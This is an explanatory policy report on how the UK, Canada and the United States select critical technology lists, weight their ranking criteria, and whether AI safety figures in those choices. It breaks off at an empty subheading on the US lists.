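# How governments select critical technologies and set research priorities for AI safety within them

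## What critical technology lists are and what governments use them for

A critical technology is one that a government has formally named as especially important to its country's prosperity, security or independence. Many governments now publish lists of critical technologies, and nearly all of these lists include artificial intelligence (AI). How a government treats a listed technology depends on why it drew up the list.

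Britain has two lists with different purposes. *The UK Science and Technology Framework (March 2023)*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named five critical technologies that ministers wanted to promote: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Since 2021 the government has also named 17 sensitive areas of the economy, under the National Security and Investment Act, to screen company takeovers. AI is on both lists, so officials have a reason to bring investors to British AI companies, but some of those investors must ask the government's permission first.

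### Terms

A critical technology list is a government's published set of critical technologies. Some governments divide each listed technology into subfields, which are narrower lines of work. Under AI, a subfield might be machine learning or interpretability, which is research into what happens inside an AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. DSIT gave each of its five technologies a one-line definition and no subfields, while Canada's lists have dozens of subfields.

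A framework document sets a government's aims and policy tools for science and technology across ministries. Britain's has ten "levers", including the choice of critical technologies, research funding, skills, procurement and regulation. The UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025), published under Labour, replaced the 2023 paper. It kept the same five critical technologies but renamed future telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies".

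AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI security protects AI systems from attack and the public from hostile use of AI. Some governments now use "AI security" where they once used "AI safety". Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AI assurance covers the testing, auditing and certification that show whether a system does what its maker claims. The terms overlap, but a ministry can do well on one and badly on another, since a model that is secure against theft can still malfunction dangerously.

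### Promotion

When a government lists a technology in order to promote it, it uses ordinary policy tools such as funding, skills policy and procurement. According to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, ministers launched the 2023 framework with £250 million for "technology missions" in AI, quantum and engineering biology. DSIT said it would forecast skills shortages in the critical technologies where it could and recruit AI leaders from abroad. It also planned to set a minimum share of government purchasing for innovation in the five technologies, so that public bodies would become early customers.

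Britain's list of five critical technologies has no legal force, because it appears in a policy paper, which creates no rights. A quantum computing company cannot claim a grant or a contract just because quantum is on the list. A robotics company can still win one, even though robotics, which regularly appeared on earlier British lists, was dropped in 2023.

Governments can also easily drop promises of this kind. The 2025 framework sets no minimum share for procurement. A new list does not necessarily mean a larger budget, either. *The Science and Technology Framework* (Rathbone, 2023), written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, compares the £370 million that ministers announced alongside the list with the £1.6 billion that the research budget had lost a few weeks earlier. Judging whether a promotional list has had any effect requires looking at budgets and contracts.

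### Protection

Governments use protective lists to keep a technology, or control over it, from those they don't trust with it. They do this mainly through investment screening (checking who buys companies), export control (checking what leaves the country) and research security (checking who works with whom). Being on a protective list can have legal force, though how much varies a good deal.

Britain's list has 17 areas. Eight are technologies in the ordinary sense: AI, quantum technologies, synthetic biology, advanced robotics, advanced materials, computing hardware, cryptographic authentication, and satellites and space. Five are infrastructure: energy, transport, civil nuclear power, communications, and data infrastructure. The other four are defence, military and dual-use goods, suppliers to the emergency services, and critical suppliers to government. Transport and suppliers to the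 emergency services are included because of the harm a hostile owner could do.

Anyone who wants to take control of a company that carries out specified activities in one of the 17 areas must notify the government and get its approval before completing the deal, according to the UK government's consultation on the *Notifiable Acquisition* regulations. A deal completed without the required approval is void under section 13 of the Act. Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or "call it in" for detailed review. After a review, ministers can impose conditions on the deal or block it. They can also unwind a completed deal, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act*.

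The list's 17 areas determine which buyers must notify the government of an acquisition, but being listed does not amount to a ban. In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and finished reviewing 1,220, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It cleared 95.6% of those without further action. Ministers made nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal. The blocked deal involved Versarien, a British maker of graphene materials, and a Chinese-backed buyer, according to Dan Spacie's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. The commentary also finds that the share of notified deals called in has stayed at about 4.5% for three years. The government's powers also cover acquisitions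 outside the 17 areas, in every part of the economy.

A buyer can break the law by misreading the screening list, so its definitions have to be tighter than those of a promotional list. In 2023 DSIT could describe AI as machines doing tasks that normally take human intelligence without the vagueness causing problems. The screening rules date from January 2022, before ChatGPT, and they caught companies that only used off-the-shelf AI in their own offices. In its response to the consultation (2026), the UK government said it would confine the AI entry largely to firms that create or modify AI systems. It also plans a new entry for water and separate ones for semiconductors and critical minerals. In late September, Spacie described these changes as still waiting for the secondary legislation they need.

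The same response also discusses AI safety. The draft AI entry covered firms that test AI systems, and some respondents asked ministers to narrow this to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of the most advanced models. The government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing affect national security. If it takes the respondents' suggestion, AI safety will be on a protective list, and a company that tests AI models for danger will need approval before a buyer can take it over.

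Canada has split its protective work between two lists, each with 11 broad areas. The newer is the *Sensitive Technology List* of February 2025. Public Safety Canada led the work, drawing on expertise from 22 departments and agencies, according to the government's announcement (Government of Canada, 2025). The stated selection criterion is potential harm to Canada's national security and defence, regardless of commercial value. A technology qualifies if it is new, has novel uses or could help an adversary, and if its transfer could cause such harm by weakening Canadian or allied forces and intelligence services or strengthening hostile ones.

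This list has less direct legal force than Britain's. The government says that officials can use it "to inform" investment reviews, export controls and research security, and in each case the binding rule sits somewhere else:

- **Investment.** In March 2025 the government revised its *Guidelines on the National Security Review of Investments* (2021), which tell investors how reviews work. The law firm Blakes, in *Canada revises its national security review guidelines for investments*, reports that the revision wrote the list into the definition of "sensitive technology". A buyer in a listed area should therefore expect closer attention, but the list does not oblige anyone to wait for approval. Notice of a takeover may still come up to 30 days after closing, as Hersh and Hollenberg explain in the *Canadian Mining Journal*'s *New critical path for critical minerals deals* (2026). They expect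 compulsory notice before closing to arrive in early 2027, for sectors that the government will name in separate regulations.
- **Exports.** Canada controls exports through another legal instrument, the Export Control List. The law firm Lavery points out that the controls reach technical data and assistance as well as goods, provided they relate to an item on that list. An exporter who consulted only the Sensitive Technology List would not have an answer.

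The older list, from January 2024, covers research. The federal granting agencies will not fund a university project that aims to advance a listed area if any researcher on the grant is affiliated with, or supported by, a "Named Research Organization", according to the University of Guelph's *STRAC Policy* page. The University of Lethbridge says these organisations are in China, Iran and Russia. A Canadian laboratory can therefore spend federal money on machine learning as long as nobody on the grant has such ties. The rule does not apply to research without federal money, and the Government of Canada's introduction to the list exempts research that only uses widely available tools, so a biologist running standard software is not "advancing" AI. For other organisations, the Government of Canada only encourages universities to be careful.

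Both Canadian lists break AI into subfields. The research list has AI chips, computer vision, data science, digital twins (live virtual models of physical objects), machine learning and language processing. The 2025 list adds generative AI and moves chips and vision to a different heading. Neither includes interpretability, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities or any other safety research. That omission is defensible because the lists are meant to identify knowledge that would hurt Canada in an adversary's hands, and much safety research would help Canada even if an adversary had it. Still, a detailed AI entry doesn't show that anyone considered safety.

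### Steering public research

Governments also use lists to tell research funders where to concentrate. In *Tomorrow's technologies*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, presents the framework's five critical technologies as the ones the country should focus on. UKRI can then design funding programmes around them.

Governments spend money on both promotion and steering. Promotion is aimed at companies, investors and public buyers, while steering is aimed at scientists, who may change what they work on because of where grants are available. The British framework does not entitle researchers in its five technologies to funding or bar researchers in other fields from receiving it. Canada's research list also applies at the grant application stage, but it is used to reject some AI applications, whereas the British list attracts them.

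The level of detail in a list matters especially for AI safety. If a list names only "artificial intelligence" as a priority, a funder could spend its whole allocation on making models faster and cheaper and still comply. A ministry can prevent this by listing subfields, if it chooses them with safety in mind.

### Own, collaborate, access

A government that names a technology as critical still has to decide how much of it the country needs to have for itself. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy proposed choosing between owning, collaborating and accessing. Owning a capability means leading its development and keeping it at home, from discovery through to production. Collaborating means contributing something of value to a joint effort with other countries. Accessing means obtaining the technology from elsewhere by purchase, agreement or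 investment. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said it would use this scheme to guide its planning for each critical technology.

The UK government's 2025 framework contains a fair example of each approach, though it does not sort its programmes under these headings. The AI Research Resource, a £300 million programme of public computing power in Bristol and Cambridge, comes closest to owning. Membership of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, is collaboration. The £6.3 billion that American technology firms have pledged for data centres in Britain is access, because the country will host machines it does not own.

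Ownership in this sense does not require British shareholders. RUSI's commentary cites a 2025 case in which ministers let a foreign-backed buyer take over Oxford Nanoscience but used a protective power to order it to keep manufacture and supply in the United Kingdom. Spacie sees British policy since 2024 as torn between guarding strategic assets and attracting foreign money, and the order is a compromise between the two.

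### Why the purpose comes first

These uses call for different choices, so a ministry has to decide what its list is for before it compares technologies. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Critical technologies* (2024) makes the fullest British argument for this, based on a review of a decade of official lists. The Academy found that methods kept changing while three criteria stayed constant: past research strength, comparative advantage and commercial viability. These criteria suit a list meant for growth, but a ministry that applies them to a security list will leave out technologies the country needs.

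Position, navigation and timing, for example, covers the systems that ships, phones and power grids use to determine their location and the time. Satellites broadcast these signals for free, so a national backup has few paying customers, but a country without one relies on other people's satellites. Experts the Academy consulted wanted it considered for this reason. Conversely, the Treasury named the creative industries as a growth sector in January 2023, but nobody has proposed screening takeovers in them.

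A ministry that mixes purposes in one list can rank technologies wrongly. Suppose one technology scores 9 out of 10 for security and 2 for market potential, and another scores 6 for both. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, with an average of 6 against 5.5, even though the first should easily rank higher on a security list. More precise scores would not fix this, because the weights are wrong, and the right weights depend on the list's purpose.

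The Academy condensed its advice into four principles:

- **Purpose.** Set clear objectives, tell the people affected, and attach policy tools and a timetable to each objective.
- **Security.** Pursue national security as well as economic advantage, and give proper weight to technologies that strengthen sovereign capability even if they offer less commercially.
- **Analysis.** Study each technology in detail, with industry and across departments, and compare the country with its rivals.
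- **Ecosystem.** Support what the chosen technologies depend on, such as research funding, skills, investment and infrastructure.

These principles rest on the Academy's historical review and on one roundtable, held on 8 July 2024 with people from universities, industry, government and finance. They are informed opinion, and the Academy did not test whether lists made this way turn out better. The first two conflict slightly, because distinct objectives need distinct strategies under the purpose principle, but a single exercise should serve two objectives under the security principle. A ministry can follow both by scoring technologies separately for each purpose and publishing both results.

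"Security" in the Academy's principles means supply chains and sovereign capability. None of the four principles addresses whether a technology might itself do harm, and neither do the lists. Governments select AI for the advantage they expect from it, or because they fear a rival will gain that advantage, and they can act on either reason without considering whether the systems are safe. None of the eight criteria that DSIT applied in 2023 mentions AI safety.

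A government could bring safety into its critical technology list by making it a selection criterion or naming it as a subfield under AI. It could also write safety into the aims of its framework document, set aside research money for it, or require it of the AI that public bodies use. If it waits until it next reviews the list, it will already have committed money and staff on other grounds.

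## How Britain scored a long list of technologies down to five

Governments usually start with a long list of technologies and narrow it down. Officials search for candidates, group similar ones, choose and weight indicators, and add up the scores. Ministers then decide how many technologies to select and whether to follow the ranking. Britain did this twice within two years. Officials published most of their workings for the 2021 Innovation Strategy, including the main weights, but hardly any for the five critical technologies in the 2023 *Science and Technology Framework*.

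### Finding and grouping candidates

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of new technologies, opportunities and threats. In Britain, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and departments, does much of this work. In early 2022 it was tracking 65 technologies, according to its *Finding the technologies that matter* (2022). To update the list, its staff collected the work of scanning teams across government, asked academics and companies what officials might have missed, and checked the result with experts.

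A technology had to be well defined and "emerging", meaning that nobody had yet commercialised it. It also had to interest several departments, contribute to growth or international influence, or help other technologies develop. The commercialisation rule works well for finding unfamiliar technologies but is hard to apply to AI, because by 2022 companies had sold machine-learning products for years, while the systems that matter most today had not yet reached the market.

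Officials then have to group what they find. The Government Office for Science's *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) describes a taxonomy of more than 350 technologies in eight families, which over 150 experts helped to build. The office wanted departments to stop using different words for overlapping things. For example, debating whether AI, machine learning or neural networks matter most makes little sense, because neural networks are a kind of machine learning, which is a kind of AI. The office accepts that any grouping is a judgement, since quantum computing belongs equally under quantum technology and computing.

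That judgement affects which technologies rank highest, because a broad entry collects more papers, patents and companies than a narrow one. If officials split a technology in two, each part is scored on only its share of them.

### The 2021 exercise: research strength

The original analysis is *Methodology to Identify Emerging Technologies with UK Commercialisation Potential* (2021), published by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which ran science policy until DSIT took over in 2023. BEIS wanted to identify technologies that Britain was both good at researching and actively turning into products.

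The consultancy Frost & Sullivan drew up the long list of 300 emerging technologies in 2018. It scored them on patents, government funding, corporate funding, technical readiness, time to impact, and the number of economic sectors and "megatrends" they would affect. BEIS and other departments then prioritised the 300 using weights that the paper does not give, and merged them into 37.

The merging was uneven. "Energy generation" covered everything from fossil fuels to solar panels, while "2D materials" (sheets one or a few atoms thick) had an entry separate from "advanced materials". BEIS split semiconductors between "microelectronics" and "compound semiconductors", and the list had no entry for telecommunications.

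Official statistics sort companies by industry codes that are too coarse for new fields, so analysts at UKRI drew up keywords for each of the 37 technologies and specialists checked them. BEIS used the keywords to pull papers, grants, patents and investments out of several databases. It sorted the results into four categories and gave each a quarter of the total weight:

- **Public funding (25%).** Research money from public bodies and charities.
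- **Research outputs (25%).** Papers, authors, citations, and a ratio that compares a paper's citations with what is normal in its field, at 6.25% each.
- **Private funding (25%).** Venture capital and private equity investment, and companies' contributions to publicly funded research projects, at 12.5% each.
- **Innovation outputs (25%).** Patents alone.

Amounts of funding and numbers of papers cannot be added together, so BEIS converted each measure to ranks from 1 to 37. Where it had no international data, as with funding, it ranked the technologies against each other within Britain. For papers, citations and patents, it compared Britain with other countries in each technology. If Britain came third in the world in two technologies, the technology in which it was closer to second place ranked higher.

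Ranks are easy to combine, but they don't show how large the gaps between technologies are. If three technologies received £500 million, £50 million and £49 million (invented figures), they would rank first, second and third, as if the gaps between them were equal.

Life sciences took the top six places. "Omics", the large-scale study of genes, proteins and other biological molecules, came first and AI came eighth. BEIS kept the top 25 for the next round.

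BEIS also reran the ranking with three other sets of weights to see how much the results depended on its choices. One set weighted all eight indicators equally, a second put three-quarters of the weight on private funding and patents, and a third put three-quarters on public funding and research outputs. BEIS judged the ranking stable because only a few technologies moved into or out of the top 25, and most of those were already close to the cutoff. Its own results, some of which appear below, suggest the ranking was less stable than that.

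| Technology | BEIS's weights | Equal weight per indicator | Mostly private funding and patents | Mostly public funding and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Agritech | 11 | 5 | 27 | 9 |
| Blockchain | 13 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Waste management | 25 | 24 | 29 | 23 |
| Geoengineering | 26 | 14 | 24 | 25 |

AI qualified whatever the weights. Geoengineering, which means large-scale intervention in natural systems to counter climate change, narrowly failed to qualify but would have done so under all three alternatives. Agritech, blockchain and waste management would each have been eliminated under one of them. All three finished in the final top ten, so three of those ten technologies owed their place in the last round to weights that BEIS could reasonably have set differently. BEIS's check did not show this because it tested each round separately.

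### The 2021 exercise: business strength

BEIS gave the remaining 25 technologies a new ranking based only on business activity. The total number of companies counted for 20% of the score, as did the number of high-growth companies that had raised equity (money from selling shares). The amount of equity investment and the number of equity deals counted for 30% each, with 20 points for the total and 10 for its growth.

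The 40:30:30 split is less balanced between companies and finance than it looks, because 80% of the weight depends on equity. Half of the companies category counts only firms that have raised equity.

The ranking changed substantially. AI came first, followed by cyber security, blockchain, augmented and virtual reality, and robotics. Energy generation, personalised medicine, waste management, disease control and agritech made up the rest of the top ten. Omics fell from first to 12th and quantum computing from tenth to 24th, while cyber security rose from 21st to second. BEIS acknowledged that digital firms are more likely to raise equity and that its data left out grants and reinvested profits. Reweighting made little difference this time. AI stayed first under every set of weights, and only one set changed which technologies were in the top ten. But every set used the same six indicators,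 so reweighting could not correct a bias towards equity.

### Where the seven families came from

The Innovation Strategy named seven broad "technology families" as its priorities, such as "AI, digital and advanced computing" and "engineering biology", rather than BEIS's ten. According to BEIS, the families came from an independent exercise by Innovate UK, the national innovation agency. The Royal Academy of Engineering, however, describes officials grouping the 25 technologies into the seven families, which suggests this was the last stage of BEIS's ranking.

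BEIS's *Evidence for the UK Innovation Strategy* (2021) explains that Innovate UK started from more than 400 technologies it was already monitoring. Innovate UK looked for technologies with large world markets over the next decade, strong interest from British universities and industry, an advantage over other countries, benefits to society, and a clear gain from public investment. BEIS then fitted its own 25 technologies into the seven families and called the two exercises "mutually supportive".

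That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the families are so broad that almost any 25 technologies would fit into them. Innovate UK later wrote that its own taxonomy, which organises the 1,000 or more technologies it supports, had inspired the families. It also says that this structure ensures coverage of all areas of science and technology.

### How weights decide a result

A small change can alter which technology ranks first. In this invented example, two technologies have the following scores out of 100 in BEIS's three business categories.

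| | Companies | Equity volume | Equity deals | Total at 40:30:30 | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| Technology B | 50 | 75 | 60 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

Each technology's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. At 40:30:30, A gets 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 50, which is 63, and beats B by 2.5 points. With equal weights and the same scores, B wins by 1.7 points.

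If companies have weight *w* and volume and deals share the rest equally, A scores 45 + 45*w* and B scores 67.5 − 17.5*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.36, so A wins only if companies count for more than 36% of the total. A ministry would struggle to show from evidence that the right weight is 40% rather than 33%.

BEIS set the weights for its research ranking in a workshop, based on how sound the data were and how important participants thought each measure was. This is sensible, but the outcome depends on who attends. The NNCTA, an American network that assesses critical technologies, notes that people weight national objectives differently and argues that transparent methods help to expose the trade-offs. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns that careless weighting can introduce bias. Ministries could reduce the problem by publishing the break-even weight for every technology close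 to the cutoff, so that readers know which choices were clear and which could have gone the other way.

### What the indicators miss

Careful weighting cannot make up for a poor indicator. Patents, citations and venture capital are popular indicators because they are cheap to collect and cover many technologies, but each leaves out a lot.

**Patents** miss inventions that companies keep secret or protect by getting to market first, as BEIS's *Evidence for the UK Innovation Strategy* points out. Companies in some countries patent more readily than those in others. BEIS allowed for this by leaving out patents filed only in the applicant's home country and by measuring specialisation, which is Britain's share of patents in one field divided by its share in all fields. If Britain held 3% of the patents in a field and 2% overall (again invented figures), it would score 1.5 and count as specialised,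 even though other countries held 97% of the patents in that field. The measure shows which fields a country concentrates on, but the country may still be weak in them.

**Citations** show which papers other researchers use. The best-known citation ranking is the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence and security think tank in Canberra. For each technology, ASPI calculates each country's share of the 10% of papers with the most citations. In the August 2024 edition, China led in 57 of 64 technologies for 2019 to 2023, up from three for 2003 to 2007, and the United States led in the other seven.

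Critics object that papers measure research, not the ability to make things. ASPI's 2024 edition put China ahead in research on advanced chip design and manufacture, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced chips. ASPI answers that the tracker gives an early sign of future capability. That defence is reasonable for a government planning ten years ahead, but the tracker is little help to one worried about its chip supply next year.

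Citation counts also depend on how strongly researchers favour work from their own country. *Paper Tiger? Chinese Science and Home Bias in Citations* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) found this preference stronger in China than in any other major country, even after allowing for China's size. Correcting for it put China fourth in the paper's citation ranking, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The paper did not apply this correction to ASPI's 64 technologies, so China's lead in any one of them may still be real. Researchers may also cite their compatriots because those compatriots do the best work in the field. Still, a ministry that uses the tracker should check how much of a country's score comes from foreign citations.

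**Venture capital** shows where investors expect profits, but many investors can make the same mistake at once. BEIS measured growth in investment between 2014–16 and 2017–19, a period that included the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. Blockchain, which BEIS defined by its use in recording cryptocurrency transactions, ranked third. Two years later, it was not among the five critical technologies.

BEIS treated past government spending as a sign of strength, so a technology could rank highly and gain a claim on more money partly because the government had already funded it.

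All of these indicators are also backward-looking. BEIS published its analysis in October 2021, using research data that ended in 2019 and a long list from 2018. This lag matters for AI, though it may not matter much for waste management.

AI safety research would score badly on nearly every measure. Much of it appears as preprints and blog posts, researchers seldom patent it, and few companies sell it. A ministry that ranked the subfields of AI by BEIS's method would probably put interpretability near the bottom, however useful the work was.

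These weaknesses do not make expert opinion alone a better basis for choosing technologies. Experts tend to favour their own fields, and outsiders cannot check an opinion by recalculating it. People can find the weaknesses in BEIS's indicators and results only because BEIS published them.

### The 2023 choice

DSIT assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria and chose five. It published the names of the criteria without definitions, so the measures below are only plausible interpretations of them.

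| Criterion | What it could measure |
|---|---|
| Sustainable environment | Help in cutting emissions, saving resources or protecting nature |
| Health and life sciences | Better treatment, longer lives or cheaper care |
| Digital economy | Gains for businesses and services that run on data |
| National security and defence | Usefulness to the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| International comparison | Britain's position against other countries in research, skills and companies |
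| Foundational | The number of other technologies that depend on it |
| Market potential | Likely future sales, and the share British firms could win |
| Threats and resilience | Exposure to hostile states or broken supply chains, and perhaps the harm the technology could do |

Unless the weights correct for it, criteria like these favour technologies that are fairly useful in many fields over those that are indispensable in one. AI can plausibly help with the environment, health, the digital economy and defence, and other technologies depend on it. Regenerative medicine might transform health care but still score close to zero on several other criteria.

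The first four criteria correspond to four national goals in an earlier exercise, described in the Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024). Officials there used a modified Delphi process, a method for collecting expert opinion in several anonymous rounds. They thought it too hard to link individual technologies directly to a goal as broad as better health, so they asked about "technical capabilities", such as delivering effective health services in people's homes.

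The exercise involved 60 experts from government, business and universities, with a panel of about 15 for each goal. The experts proposed capabilities, which officials merged into a list of 10 to 20 for each goal. Each panel then scored its list from 1 ("not directly relevant") to 5 ("essential"), and officials calculated the average and spread of the scores. Each panel held a workshop to discuss the ten capabilities on which its members disagreed most, and scored them again. The final list had 68 capabilities.

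Anonymous scoring makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to sway the rest, and a second vote lets people change their minds. But the experts scored 68 capabilities, so somebody still had to judge how much technologies such as AI or quantum computing would contribute to each one before the government could choose among them. The Government Office for Science has not published that step, and its account does not cover the other four criteria.

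The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called its approach "robust and repeatable". Yet the framework contains no scores or weights, and DSIT does not seem to have released any since. An outsider therefore cannot check:

- which technologies were on the list of more than 50, and whether AI was one entry or several
- what evidence officials used for each criterion
- how much each criterion counted, and whether a very low score on one could rule a technology out
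- how close the sixth technology came, and why robotics missed out
- whether ministers changed the order

One argument for keeping some of this secret is that a frank score for national security could show a rival government where Britain is weak. That does not explain why DSIT withheld the weights, the definitions or the scores for market potential. Later practice has been only a little more open. The Department for Business and Trade's *Technical Annex* (2025) explains how officials scored industries from 1 to 5 for the new industrial strategy, but omits the individual scores.

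The best available check is to look up the 2023 choices in the 2021 rankings.

| 2023 critical technology | Nearest entry in 2021 | Research rank (of 37) | Business rank (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI and machine learning | 8 | 1 |
| Engineering biology | Synthetic biology | 5 | 16 |
| Quantum technologies | Quantum computing | 10 | 24 |
| Semiconductors | Microelectronics | 24 | 21 |
| | Compound semiconductors | 30 | Did not qualify |
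| Future telecommunications | None | – | – |

Of the five technologies, only AI had made the final ten in 2021. The government had since changed its criteria. BEIS had looked for commercial promise, while DSIT also considered security, resilience and the needs of other technologies. Semiconductors might have done better in 2021 as a single entry, but their selection two years later reflected the new criteria rather than a sudden improvement in British chip companies.

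Pressure for that change had been building. In May 2021 Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, wrote to the government's chief scientific adviser (*Critical and emerging technologies*, 2021). He repeated the call in the committee's 5G report for the government to identify the technologies most likely to matter to Britain's prosperity and security over the next ten to twenty years. In *Identifying the technologies that will be key to the UK's future*, the former science minister David Willetts calls the return of security the biggest change in British science and technology policy in a decade, and credits the defence and security experts who set up and staffed the government's new science and technology council. Security is therefore the most likely reason the government chose telecommunications and semiconductors, but nobody outside government can confirm this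 without the scores.

It is also unclear how closely anyone had to follow the scores. An official told a committee of the UK Parliament that the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, a unit in the Cabinet Office, was responsible for identifying critical technologies. DSIT wrote that its assessment had "informed" the choice of five, so ministers could have overruled it. They are entitled to do so, since choosing between health and defence is a political decision, but they should have disclosed it if they did.

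### Whether to add a test for safety

The "threats and resilience" criterion comes closest to covering whether people can make a technology safe, but DSIT probably meant threats to a technology rather than risks from it. Elsewhere in the framework, it promised a plan for each critical technology to protect Britain's advantage from "state threats". DSIT also wrote of mitigating the risks of engineering biology and managing those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but it listed both as work to do after choosing the technologies.

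The argument for a safety criterion is that selecting a technology brings it money, which speeds up its development. With slightly different weights, for example, geoengineering would have entered BEIS's top 25 because of its papers, patents and funding, and no indicator would have measured the risk that a mistake could damage the climate of other countries.

Two earlier projects show that officials can consider safety when scanning for new technologies, but not that doing so made the technologies safer. In the first, BEIS compiled a list of about 500 innovations likely to reach the market within ten years, and Steer-ED's *Prioritisation of future innovations* turned it into a priority list for the Regulatory Horizons Council. The council, which advises on regulation, was looking for promising innovations that needed new rules for their "rapid and safe introduction". The second, the EU-funded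 project behind TechEthos' *Impacts driven Horizon Scan* (2022), aimed to build ethical values into new technologies from the beginning, including climate engineering and neurotechnology.

Officials could score subfields of AI separately and publish the spread of scores along with the average. Safety is hard to score because "AI" covers both spam filters and systems that can break into computer networks, and no single number describes both. Experts also disagree widely about the most advanced systems. But the Government Office for Science has scored capabilities as vague as effective health care at home, using a method designed to bring disagreement into the open.

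A more serious difficulty is that nobody has settled whether the score should raise or lower a technology's rank. Suppose experts conclude that no one yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. If that lowers AI's rank, AI might drop off the list. British companies would still use foreign systems, but the government would have less reason to fund research into the dangers. If it raises AI's rank, because a dangerous technology needs attention, AI will rank higher as it gets more dangerous. If the list is meant to promote technologies, AI would also receive subsidies.

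Adding safety as a ninth weighted criterion would not achieve much, because high scores on the other criteria can make up for a low safety score. With nine equal weights, a hypothetical technology that scores 80 on all eight existing criteria and 0 on safety averages 71.1, which still beats a technology that scores 70 on everything.

A separate assessment would avoid both problems. Officials would choose the technologies as they do now. Before announcing them, they would write down the worst plausible harms from each, whether anyone knows how to prevent those harms, and what research is missing. A technology with a poor result would stay on the list, but the government would have to set aside money for the missing research and attach safety conditions to its other support for the technology. Under this system, the government would have announced a safety budget for AI when it named AI as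 one of the five technologies in March 2023.

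## How United States agencies agree a list and what it says about AI safety

United States agencies have selected critical technologies by agreement instead of by scoring. The country has published four lists since 2020, none with scores or weights. The last three include subfields, unlike Britain's list of five critical technologies, and some of the subfields under AI are about safety.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, is responsible for the list of what American officials call "critical and emerging technologies". OSTP has worked on it with the National Science and Technology Council, through which departments coordinate research policies, and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy.

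### How agencies reach agreement

The first list was an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). Departments and agencies told National Security Council staff which technologies were priorities for their own missions, and the White House printed the resulting 20 areas in alphabetical order. Under the strategy, the United States would lead in the highest-priority areas, work as a peer with its allies in others, and manage the risks in the rest, but the White House did not say which areas belonged in which group.

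Also in 2020, the National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee to work out the subfields. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) has the fullest official account of how this was done. The subcommittee had members from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices. They ranged from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to the Department of Agriculture and the National Science Foundation, and they worked for a year:

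1. Experts from each body named the subfields that their own organisation thought might be critical to national security.
2. The subcommittee turned these nominations into a single list, choosing core technologies over applications where it could.
3. OSTP coordinated the result with the National Security Council, and the final list reflected "an interagency consensus".

Each organisation therefore applied its own test of what was critical. The council did not publish the nominations, the rejected candidates or how members settled disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence each member had. C4ISRNET's *White House recognizes hypersonics, directed energy as critical technologies* (2022) reported that the list closely reflected a technology plan the Pentagon's research chief had signed a week earlier. The Pentagon may have dominated the discussion, or officials who had spent a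 year in the same meetings may have reached similar conclusions.

The same 18 bodies agreed the next list, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024). The fourth list, by contrast, is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which names no subcommittee, lists no members and mentions no consensus. The White House does not seem to have explained since how it drew up the list. OSTP may well have consulted the same agencies, but nobody outside government can assume that they agreed to the changes.

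### Four lists in six years

| | October 2020 | February 2022 | February 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | 20 | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| Subfields | None | 103 | About 120 | 87 |
| Subfields under AI | None | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| What counts as critical | Critical, or potentially so, to national security advantage | "Potentially significant" to national security | "Potentially significant" to national security | Critically important to national security, now or possibly later |
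| Published process | Agencies named their priorities | 18 bodies agreed over a year | 18 bodies agreed | None |

The definition of a critical technology has become stricter, at least in its wording. In 2020 a technology was critical if the National Security Council had assessed it as critical, so outsiders had no criteria to check. The definition used in 2022 and 2024 would cover almost any advanced technology. In 2026 the White House said that it was no longer trying to list every technology relevant "or even important" to national security, but it still gave no test for distinguishing important technologies from critically important ones.

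The first three documents cite no law that requires a list, but the 2026 strategy fulfils a requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Under the act, OSTP must update the country's science plans to support each new National Security Strategy. PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, *Strategy and Report on the Nation's Economic Security, Science, Research, and Innovation*, gives the time limit as 90 days. The president's security strategy dates from 2025, so the limit had passed by the end of March 2026. OSTP released its strategy on 18 August, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026).

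The list also has a stronger role in funding than before. In 2022 and 2024 the council warned against treating it as a priority list for policy or funding. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, identified one concrete use of the 2024 list, which was guiding efforts to ease visas for foreign experts. In 2026 the White House told agencies to give the listed areas "a dedicated focus" in their research and to prioritise them in early-stage partnerships with companies. A separate yearly memorandum still sets the research budget priorities. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* adds that agencies consult the list when they write export controls, screen foreign investment and vet research proposals.

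#### What officials added and dropped

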